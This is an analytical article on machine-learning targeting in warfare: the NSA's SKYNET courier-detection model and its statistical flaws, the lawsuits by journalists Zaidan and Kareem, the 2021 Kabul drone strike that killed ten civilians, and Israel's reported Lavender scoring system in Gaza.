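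The forest did far better, wrongly flagging only 0.18% of ordinary phones, or 180 out of 100,000, at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. The analysts claimed in the slide's title that false alarm rates were very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

With seven phones, "half" means three or four, so a model that finds half of them could easily find anything from a fifth to four-fifths of couriers in general. The slides also don't rule out that some of the seven phones belonged to the same person. According to the second deck, suspects are expected to swap SIM cards, and a courier who did so could account for two or more pairs. The analysts would then have trained the model on one of a man's phones and tested it on another, which would make the test too easy.

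### More couriers from old reports

To get more examples, the analysts searched Anchory, an NSA store of intelligence reports, for reports containing both "courier" and "S2I11", apparently the designation of an NSA office. They extracted the selectors from these reports and kept only mobile phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns in a tracking tool called SmartTracker. Training the random forest on these numbers as well as the known couriers reduced the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008%, or eight ordinary phones out of 100,000, at the same miss rate.

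The analysts reported these results for each model. The last two columns show how many of the highest-scoring phones, out of all 55 million, were already under NSA surveillance.

| Model | Examples of couriers | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Under surveillance in top 500 | Under surveillance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
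| Centroid, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Centroid, outgoing calls | Known couriers | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
| Random forest, outgoing calls | Known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, outgoing calls | Known couriers and selectors from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The added selectors had two problems. A report about a courier may also mention the phones of his brother, his landlord and the shop he calls, so some of the new "couriers" were probably just people who knew one. The filter for interesting travel was the more serious problem, because the model also used travel to identify couriers. Suppose the search had produced 200 phones, 150 of them belonging to people who rarely went anywhere. The filter would have removed those 150, including any real couriers among them, and the remaining 50 would have made it look as if couriers always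 travel. So the model was, to some extent, learning the analysts' idea of what a courier looks like.

The improvement could be real, because the analysts seem to have still measured it on the seven original pairs and not on the phones they had added. But known couriers' phones were likely to appear in reports about couriers. Unless the analysts also removed each test phone from the added selectors, it could have ended up back in the training data. No such check appears in the slides.

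The original seven may also have been unusual couriers, since their phone habits may have been part of the reason the NSA identified them. A courier who leaves his phone at home or borrows someone else's is much less likely to be among the known couriers, and the test could not show whether the model would find him.

The mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the list the real couriers come, moved the other way. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new selectors. A held-out courier with the second-highest score has a reciprocal rank of 1/2, and one who comes hundredth has 1/100. The measure averages these values over all the couriers, so higher is better, and it depends almost entirely on the few who rank highest.

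The false alarm rate can have improved while the mean reciprocal rank got worse. The false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the courier in the middle of the seven, who had about 180 ordinary phones above him in the first forest and about eight in the second. The best-placed couriers seem to have slipped down a little. Analysts with limited time would start at the top of the list, so the mean reciprocal rank is arguably closer to what they needed. But if the analysts averaged over seven pairs, a single courier slipping from second place to fourth would lower the mean by more than the whole reported difference. The final slide gives the 0.008% false alarm rate together with a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", which belongs to the earlier forest, so someone who read only that slide would not know that the mean reciprocal rank had become worse.

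### One phone in 12,500

A false alarm rate of 0.008% means that the model wrongly flags one ordinary phone in 12,500. That is less than a tenth of the highest rate that would give 90% precision in the example district. But SKYNET searched 55 million selectors for a handful of people, while one man in 100 in the district was a fighter.

At this rate the model would produce 4,400 false alarms. If there were 100 real couriers, it would find 50, and its precision would be 50 out of 4,450, or about 1%. With 1,000 couriers it would find 500, and its precision would be about 10%. Most flagged phones would belong to couriers only if al-Qaeda's leaders had more than 8,800 couriers in Pakistan, and nobody has suggested that they had that many. The first forest, with its false alarm rate of 0.18%, would produce 99,000 false alarms, and its precision with 1,000 couriers would be at most about 0.5%.

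The figure of 4,400 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from eight phones in a random sample. Allowing only for chance in the sampling, the true number of false alarms across Pakistan could be anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700. The error could be larger if the test was too easy in any of the ways described above.

The NSA may not have treated all of those phones as couriers'. The slides discuss the top 100 and the top 500, a much stricter threshold. Precision may well have been higher there, but the test cannot show how high. Its sample of 100,000 phones was too small to measure such a low false alarm rate, since 500 phones out of 55 million correspond to less than one phone in the sample.

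### Counting phones already under surveillance

For the full population, the analysts instead counted how many of the top-scoring selectors the NSA had already "tasked", meaning that it was already collecting their communications. The top 500 included 21 tasked selectors, compared with an expected 0.64 if the phones had been picked at random. The top 100 included six, compared with an expected 0.13, which the analysts reported as a 46-fold improvement over chance. In the title of one slide, they wrote that the 21 phones lead "us to believe that we're on the right track".

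Phones of interest to the NSA were heavily over-represented on the model's list, so the model wasn't just picking travellers at random. But the agency monitors phones for many reasons, and the people on the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Being under surveillance is therefore a second proxy for being a courier, in addition to phone behaviour. Flagging a Pakistani intelligence officer who travelled constantly between Peshawar and Lahore would have counted as a success.

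The measure also counts any earlier mistakes by the NSA as successes. If analysts had put innocent people under surveillance because they travelled a lot or met militants, a model that gave such people high scores would find them again and appear more accurate. If the NSA had started monitoring the other 479 phones on the list because of their scores, the share under surveillance would have risen to 100% without anyone having found a courier. The slides mention "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" but not what the agency did about them.

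On the last slide, the analysts wrote that the high number of tasked selectors was "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test, and that much remained to be done.

### Ahmad Zaidan

To illustrate what the model could find, the analysts showed the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The slide shows his photograph and a watch-list number, describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and mentions that he works for Al Jazeera.

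The number came from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a government database of more than a million names, so the government must already have had a file on him, and the accusation did not originate with SKYNET. The Intercept points out that the slides contain no evidence for the label. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, written a book about him and received some of his taped messages for broadcast. In December 2011, half a year before the slides, he released a documentary on bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan, having spoken to Taliban fighters, officials and other journalists for it. Peter Bergen, who has also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that any journalist who had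 spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by the same standard.

Letters that American forces took from bin Laden's house also suggest that he treated Zaidan as a useful reporter, not as a member of his organisation. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get the questions of "brother Ahmad Zaydan" for the planned film, and suggested timing it for the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He wanted any further influence on the film to be indirect and did not want Zaidan to interview his family. Earlier that year he had warned that the Americans might be monitoring journalists, Zaidan in particular, without their knowledge, and might put a tracking chip in their belongings.

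So the NSA had an obvious reason to watch Zaidan's phone, since somebody whom bin Laden might agree to meet could lead the agency to bin Laden. Whether such a man is a member of al-Qaeda or an outsider with good contacts matters little for surveillance, but it decides whether he may be killed in a strike. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," Zaidan said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*. He also feared that someone else might attack him and leave America to take the blame. Syrian state television had already accused him of belonging to al-Qaeda after he reported from a rebel stronghold in 2012.

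The analysts could also have taken his place at the top of the list as a sign that the model worked, since he was already listed as an al-Qaeda member. Anyone reviewing his file could then have taken the high score as further evidence that he was a member. Both inferences are weak, because a journalist's meetings with militants would lead to both the listing and the score. A spokesman for the Committee to Protect Journalists said in a statement (CPJ 2015) that with enough data, anyone can end up matching a "suspicious" pattern, and that journalists who move between many parts of society are especially exposed.

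### The dispute over the model

The slides attracted little technical scrutiny until February 2016, when the news site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball to look at them. Ball is a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which estimates death tolls in conflicts. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes his best-known criticism. He said that there are very few known terrorists with which to train and test such a model, and that if the NSA used the same records for both, its assessment of the model's fit was "completely bullshit".

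The analysts do not seem to have tested the classifier on the same couriers they trained it on. The slides state that they held out each pair and trained on the rest, though the held-out phones could have re-entered the training data through the intelligence reports. They may have tested it on the same ordinary users, however. They trained the random forest on 100,000 random selectors and reported its false alarm rate on 100,000 test selectors, without stating that these were different phones. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples. If the two samples were the same, it would have learned that those particular phones were innocent, and the 0.008% figure would be very weak evidence of its false alarm rate among the other 55 million.

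Ball's other objections do not depend on this. He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the NSA had trained it on too little data, used unrepresentative data, and validated it inadequately. The two objections about the data seem clearly right, because six or seven phones cannot represent all the ways couriers live, and the extra selectors had gone through a filter that made them more alike. The size of the resulting error is unknown, but low precision follows from the NSA's own figures even if all of them are correct.

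Whether any of this matters for strikes depends on what the agency did with the list. Martin Robbins, a columnist at *The Guardian*, objected to the coverage by The Intercept and Ars Technica. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts that he questioned whether and how SKYNET's output was used to choose targets. Two law professors, Chris Jenks and Geoffrey Corn, had raised similar objections to earlier reporting on targeting by phone data.

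One can also defend the model's selection of Zaidan. The analysts had asked for phones that behaved like those of couriers, and his was a correct match because he travelled between the same cities and had contacts in the same circles. On this view, the people who had listed him as a member of al-Qaeda made any mistake there was, and the model only found someone the agency would naturally want to know about.

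This seems a good defence of SKYNET as a way of deciding whose phone to examine next. If an analyst then spends an hour on each flagged phone, a precision of 1% or even less may be acceptable, since a false alarm wastes an hour of the analyst's time and intrudes on an innocent person's privacy. The defence does not justify using the score to decide whom to attack. Even on this account, the model finds people who behave like couriers but cannot tell which of them are couriers, and that limitation is what matters legally.

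Even a real courier is not automatically a lawful target. Someone who carries orders for an attack might well be one. But on Heller's view of signature strikes, producing propaganda does not make someone a lawful target, and delivering it seems no worse. In 2004 somebody left a bin Laden tape at the gate of Zaidan's office in Islamabad. That person was a courier in the ordinary sense, and their phone might have scored highly too.

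The government has not stated how SKYNET fitted into its operations, and several basic facts remain unknown:

- whether the programme ever went beyond the experiments in the slides, and what became of the people it flagged;
- whether any strike relied on a SKYNET score, even as one piece of evidence among several;
- how many couriers the NSA believed there were;
- why the government listed Zaidan, and whether it ever removed him.

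Nobody has publicly identified a person who died because of a SKYNET score. The dates also limit which strikes the programme could have influenced. By mid-2012 the drone campaign in Pakistan was eight years old, but the findings from the model in the slides were still "preliminary". An earlier version may have been in use, but there is no evidence of it.

Just Security thinks human analysts and commanders much more likely used metadata analysis as one of several sources than let a program choose the targets. Jim Treinen, a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, made the same guess to SC Magazine, but added "or at least I would hope so". The law treats a computer's score the same as an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. The important questions are how much weight the person deciding gives the information and what he does to check it.

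Just Security still warns of two risks. Metadata mostly shows associations and correlations, so relying on it could lead to people being targeted for whom they know, when the legal test is what they have done. The government also spends far more on tools for finding targets than on tools for recognising civilians. The law requires only feasible checks, and a commander with almost no tools for recognising civilians may conclude that further checks are not feasible. The slides do not show that either risk materialised.

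### "We kill people based on metadata"

Reports about SKYNET often quote Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA and then the CIA. The quote comes from a debate about the NSA's powers with David Cole, a Georgetown University law professor, at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014 (Jeffery, 2014, *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*). Before Hayden's remark, Cole had quoted Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, who had said that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life" and that with enough of it "you don't really need content" (Just Security, *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*).

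Hayden called the description "absolutely correct" and said "we kill people based on metadata", but added, "that's not what we do with this metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) took "this metadata" to mean the records of Americans' phone calls that the NSA was collecting in the United States, which were the subject of the debate.

Without its last sentence, Hayden's remark sounds like a confession about surveillance of everybody, but he was trying to reassure Americans about their own records. The omitted sentence offers no reassurance to people in Pakistan or Yemen. Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, did say that metadata was a basis for killing, but he did not say how it was used. A force can use metadata to locate a man it has already identified by other means, or to pick out suspects in the first place, as the SKYNET analysts tried to do. Hayden had left the CIA in 2009,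 three years before the slides, so his remark cannot establish that anyone used SKYNET for strikes.

### Two journalists go to court

In March 2017 Zaidan sued the American government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held parts of Syria. Both believed that the government had put them on its "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes this as the informal name for the list of people the government considers legitimate subjects of targeted killing or capture. The two men wanted the courts to declare their inclusion unlawful and to order the government to remove them or let them contest it. The defendants included the CIA, the Department of Defense and President Donald Trump, whom the district court later dismissed from the case.

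Zaidan's evidence was the SKYNET slide. The government argued that he could not rely on a classified document, although it was available online. The judge rejected that argument in June 2018 but dismissed his claims for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury caused by the defendant. She reasoned that accepting his claim would require finding it plausible that everyone on SKYNET's list of potential terrorists was also on the kill list, and there was no evidence for that. He had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. Zaidan did not appeal.

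Kareem had never appeared in a leaked document, but he had survived five explosions in the summer of 2016. Two hit the office of his news organisation in Idlib. A third hit a place near Aleppo where he had just finished an interview. In the fourth, a missile destroyed a vehicle that he and his staff used, and the blast overturned the one he was sitting in. The fifth was a few yards from his car. The district court found it plausible that the United States had targeted him and allowed his constitutional claims to proceed, including the claim that the government had denied him due process.

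After two months of settlement talks failed, Kareem asked the government to disclose whether it had targeted him, on what basis, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In September 2019 the court accepted the claim and dismissed the case because it saw no feasible way to hold a trial without risking the disclosure of secrets.

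Kareem lost the appeal in January 2021, on different grounds. Judge Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, wrote for a unanimous panel that Kareem had no standing either. Idlib and Aleppo were battlefields where Russia, Iran, Turkey and the United States supported different sides, and the Syrian government routinely attacked journalists. Kareem's best evidence against the United States was that the missile that struck the vehicle was a Hellfire, which American drones carry, but his lawyer conceded at the hearing that nobody could be certain of this. Henderson thought that even if the missile was American, nothing showed that it was meant for Kareem and not for someone else nearby. The court threw out the earlier judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case for lack of standing, without deciding whether the state secrets privilege applied.

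The panel worried about how many people would fit Kareem's description. Henderson wrote that if Kareem's evidence were enough, anyone in a war zone who used an electronic device, had been near several explosions and had had some contact with local militants could plausibly claim to be a target. This argument about base rates is sound, and it applies equally to an agency that draws conclusions about people from their phones and contacts. But the court required Kareem to rule out the innocent explanations before it would hear his case, while neither he nor Zaidan could find out whether the government had done the same before labelling them.

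The Supreme Court declined to hear Kareem's case in November 2021 and gave no reasons, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021). Jennifer Gibson, who led the group's work on extrajudicial killing, said the decision let the programme continue "in the shadows". No court decided whether either man had been on a list, or whether phone records could be enough to justify putting someone on one.

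## The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

An American drone strike killed ten members of one family in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Outsiders know far more about this strike than about the cases of Zaidan and Kareem, who never learned what the American government knew about them or how it had read the evidence. Journalists reached the house within a day, the military published a timed log of its surveillance, and the *New York Times* later sued for part of the investigation file.

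Thousands of people had gathered at Kabul airport hoping for a flight out as the United States left Afghanistan after twenty years of war. On 26 August a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans there, and commanders expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, described the warnings in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders in Kabul and the strike cell (the team in Qatar that controlled the strike) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. The threats included rockets, suicide vests and car bombs, and one of the most frequent details was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

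Knowing to look for a Corolla was almost useless on its own. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and that threat reports often mention them. The strike cell therefore used a location to pick out one Corolla among many.

### Eight hours of surveillance

Analysts believed that ISIS-K planners were using a compound in Kabul, and on the morning of 29 August as many as six Reaper drones were watching it. At 8.52 a white Corolla stopped there. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, 43, had worked for years for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. The military did not know who he was when the drone fired, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Firstpost republished. This was in substance a signature strike, although the Pentagon called it self-defence.

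The strike cell followed Ahmadi for the rest of his working day. He collected colleagues, went to the group's office, visited another office building and came back. Men loaded the boot of his car, and at 3.47 he left with three passengers, whom he dropped off one by one. At 4.51 he backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The missile hit the car at 4.53.

Central Command never released its investigation, but the *Times* obtained 66 partly redacted pages of it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes them in detail. The pages include the analysts' reasons for treating what they saw as signs of an attack. The table compares those reasons, and others that officials gave later, with the explanations from reporters and Ahmadi's family and colleagues.

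| What the drones showed | How the military read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car in the warnings | The country's most common vehicle |
| A stop at the watched compound | A visit to ISIS-K planners | The home of Ahmadi's boss |
| A man handing over a bag | The bomber of 26 August had used a computer bag | His employer's laptop |
| Men unloading bags and jugs at 11.19 | An ISIS-K cell leader was reportedly dropping off supplies at about that time | Containers he brought to the office to fill with water |
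| Many stops and an "erratic route" | Avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K told its members to do | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| Men loading the boot with care | Explosives, judging by "careful handling and size" | Water for his home, where the supply was unreliable |
| Parking behind high walls near the airport | A staging point for the attack | His home |
| A man shutting the gate and someone running in the courtyard | Accomplices | Relatives, including children who ran out to greet him |

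### How ordinary conduct became confirmation

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who later reviewed the strike, blamed it partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. The bias does not require anyone to misperceive what is on the screen. Ahmadi really did receive a bag and carry heavy containers. What matters is how much each observation should change the estimate that a car belongs to a plot:

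odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this if the car is part of a plot ÷ chance of seeing it if it is not)

Suppose the stop at the compound gave the car a 5% chance of belonging to the plot, or odds of 1 to 19. The analysts then see bags, frequent stops, heavy containers and a house near the airport. If four in five attackers would show each of these features, and so would four in five aid workers on an ordinary day, the features aren't evidence either way and the chance remains 5%. An analyst who concentrates on how well the behaviour fits a plot may guess that only one in five innocent drivers would show each feature. He then multiplies the odds by four for each feature, reaches 256 to 19, and is 93% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show how an analyst can become much more confident over eight hours of watching without learning anything new about whether the car belongs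 to the plot.

The analyst misjudged how likely a civilian would be to behave as Ahmadi did. Estimating that requires knowing how people in Kabul live, including how often men share a car to work or carry water home. Ahmadi's job also explained most of the observations, so the analyst should not have counted them as separate pieces of evidence.

The belief that Ahmadi was an ISIS-K bomber also became hard to disprove. The strike cell counted his winding route as evasion, but a direct drive towards the airport would surely have looked worse. He stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, which an ISIS-K bomber had good reason to avoid, and parked in a shopping centre's garage. Neither seems to have reduced the cell's suspicion. One person interviewed by the military said that by the time the car reached the house, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day. Officials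 still worried that they might lose the target.

The starting estimate was also wrong. Said told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the error was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In September McKenzie still maintained that the compound was ISIS-K's and that militants fired rockets from it the day after the strike. The military's investigators placed the launch about 200 metres away, and *Times* journalists identified the vehicle used as a white Toyota. The warning was apparently close to the truth, but the strike cell linked it to the wrong building and therefore to the wrong car. McKenzie said that limited resources had prevented his forces from tracking anyone else as closely as Ahmadi, so the false match may have lost them a chance to find the real attackers.

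### "Reasonable certainty"

According to McKenzie, the strike cell and leaders on the ground had "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat, the standard they applied under the rules of engagement for self-defence. He expected later strikes in Afghanistan to meet a higher standard. Obama's 2013 guidance had required "near-certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. McKenzie did not define reasonable certainty or attach a probability to it. Asked how long it had taken to confirm the target, he said that over a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the car's position, its nearness to the airport and the intercepted signals had together led to the decision.

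The analyst in the example, who is 93% sure, could honestly say he had met this standard. That seems to be its main weakness, because a standard that depends on the attackers' confidence offers little protection against an error that makes them more confident.

A commander acting in self-defence can arguably accept less certainty, because wrongly sparing a bomber may lead to as many deaths as on 26 August. But how much certainty he should demand also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. American forces had already closed the airport gates, and by one account the attack had been put off for a day. Following the car for longer would still have been risky, because the drones might have lost it or it might have reached the airport perimeter within minutes.

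McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but also said that his forces had no time to establish a pattern of life. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first applies to the car and the second to the house. The drones had followed the car for eight hours, but it had been in the courtyard for only two minutes. The strike cell reported only two adult men there, one inside the car and one outside. To protect civilians, it fired while the car was parked and set the missile to explode inside it. It also expected the walls to shield pedestrians in the street.

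Inside the compound, children were running towards the car. Romal Ahmadi, Zemari's brother, told Ghassim in *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S* that his three children had gone out to welcome their uncle. Said's team later found evidence in the video of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Khan confirmed that a CIA drone also observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The pages that the *Times* obtained do not mention this. The military's drone teams could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat.

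The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi; his children Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and five children aged two to seven.

### From "righteous" to "honest mistake"

Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Two to three hours after it, analysts who had gone through the footage frame by frame concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command said publicly that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Hours later it acknowledged that explosions after the strike might have caused some, but did not mention the children.

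The next day, General Taylor called the car "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat" and cited significant secondary explosions, according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called the strike "righteous". Officials took the fireball as proof of a bomb, much as analysts had done with the containers. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. The *Washington Post* found no sign of a second, larger explosion, according to The Irish Times.

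The *Times* and the *Post* published their investigations on about 10 September. A week later McKenzie admitted a "tragic mistake", said he was "fully responsible" and apologised. TRT World's *Families of Afghan drone attack victims* reported that Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin had called Ahmadi's activities that day "completely harmless". McKenzie had ordered an investigation within a day of the strike, before either newspaper published, but he acknowledged using some of the *Times*'s findings. Reporters did not have the access to most drone strike sites in Waziristan that they had in Kabul.

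Austin then ordered a further review, which Said completed in 45 days after interviewing 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is classified. A one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law, including the law of war. Its three main reasons are that those involved genuinely believed they faced an imminent threat, that the danger at the airport was very high, and that they had to judge in real time what Said could study at leisure. Said told reporters that their conclusion "was not unreasonable. It just turned out to be wrong," according to The Washington Times (2021). He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing, and a review of how forces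 check for civilians before they fire.

### Objections to the review

Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, asked how there could be a mistake if no one had acted wrongly. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said's answer was "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". This is possible, since one person may report that men are loading a car carefully, another may infer explosives, and a commander may hear only about the explosives. But someone would still be responsible for designing the process that failed. A former officer who had run many such operations argued in National Review's *The Stunning Lack of Accountability for the Botched U.S. Drone Strike* (2021) that the mistakes probably occurred at much higher levels than Said had examined.

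Other critics thought the problem extended beyond this strike. The Intercept wrote that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin", and Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents the victims' families, asked how many earlier targets had died because of the same bias. There is not enough public evidence to answer her question. Said limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities, reasoning that planned strikes draw on days of information. In the example above, though, longer surveillance would only strengthen the wrong conclusion unless someone corrected the estimate of what innocent people do.

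The summary also gives much stronger evidence that the belief was honest than that it was reasonable. Reasonableness depends on what the strike cell could have checked, such as who lived at the watched compound, and the summary does not cover this. Kwon's group and the ACLU cannot test Said's conclusion without the classified report.

Said stressed that commanders could still hold people to account. Austin asked for recommendations from General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, and from McKenzie, who had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike. According to CBS News, their recommendations did not address accountability. The Pentagon followed their advice and announced in December 2021 that it would discipline no one, and its spokesman John Kirby said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", as TRT World's *'God will punish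 them'* reported. Official and press accounts differ on who approved the strike. McKenzie said the strike cell's commander held the authority, while KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* names Major General Christopher Donahue, who was in Kabul.

### What the family has received

In October 2021 the Pentagon promised the family help with moving to the United States and a condolence payment, which is a goodwill gesture, not compensation or an admission of fault. A year after the strike, only 11 of the 144 people the government had promised to help had reached the United States, and 32 were still in Afghanistan, according to the ACLU. Emal Ahmadi, another of Zemari's brothers, whose three-year-old daughter Malika died in the strike, arrived around the end of 2022.

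The payment had not arrived by May 2023, when The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) described survivors struggling in California. In an interview with Ghassim, apparently from autumn 2024, the family said they had still received nothing, were living on food stamps and had moved to Kansas City because it was cheaper. Their lawyers said confidential talks with the government were continuing. Congress authorises $3 million a year for condolence payments, but the Pentagon told Ghassim that it had made only one such payment since 2020, for a different strike in Afghanistan.

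The United Nations said in September 2026 that most civilian victims of the war had received no justice, reparation or acknowledgement, according to AFP's *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says* (2026). The Ahmadis did receive an acknowledgement, and some of them got a new home. They had also wanted an apology in person, but Emal said in December 2021 that they had heard only through the media that the Americans were sorry.

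## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved strikes on men after checking each of them for about 20 seconds, because a machine-learning system called Lavender had already rated them as likely militants. Two years earlier, the strike cell in Kabul had followed one car for eight hours. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call published on 3 April, first described the system. Its main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that produced targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, and the Israeli military denies much of what they said.

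The war had begun six months earlier, on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza in a campaign against Hamas and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

### What the officers described

In Israel's earlier wars, according to the officers, the army deliberately bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and work out when he was there. The list of these targets had a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and so did not know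 who they were.

The army used Lavender to identify suspected militants. By the officers' account, it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it rated other people by how closely they resembled those members. Four of the six officers said it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B. said this was the peak and that the total kept changing with the threshold.

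The full list of Lavender's inputs is not public. The best public guide is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, when the war began. Writing under a pen name, he described a "target machine" that closely resembles Lavender, without naming Lavender. The machine would combine phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant would raise a person's score, as would changing phones every few months or moving house often.

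In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a public lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from a set of known members and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has confirmed. If so, the training data would contain no confirmed civilians who resemble militants, such as a militant's brother, and these are the people the model is most likely to misclassify.

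About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to make sure that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women, and they could do this by listening to the target's voice. B. spent 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

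A system called Where's Daddy? tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home, which the officer then marked for bombing. The officers said the army attacked homes because the surveillance system could easily link each person to a house. They said the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and in the first weeks allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each such target.

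One of the officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the approval of Lavender's lists two weeks into the war, or with another officer's recollection that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems after ground troops entered Gaza. So even if all six officers were honest, their accounts do not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

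### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) sets out the steps before a strike. An analyst must identify the target, using the database as an aid but never as the only basis. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, and must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. The statement treats Habsora ("the Gospel"), a separate tool that suggests buildings, in the same way.

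Lieutenant Colonel Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, made the same defence in April 2024. SpaceWar objected that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of alleged members is in effect a list of potential targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) noted that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
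|---|---|---|
| A tool called Lavender holds data on alleged members of armed groups | The military | Confirms it |
| A tool ranked people by their likeness to known militants, and officers set a threshold | An officer, in a 2023 lecture | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
| A sample check found 90% of matches correct | Unnamed officers | Has published no error rate |
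| Officers checked junior targets only for their sex | Unnamed officers | Says an analyst must examine every target independently |
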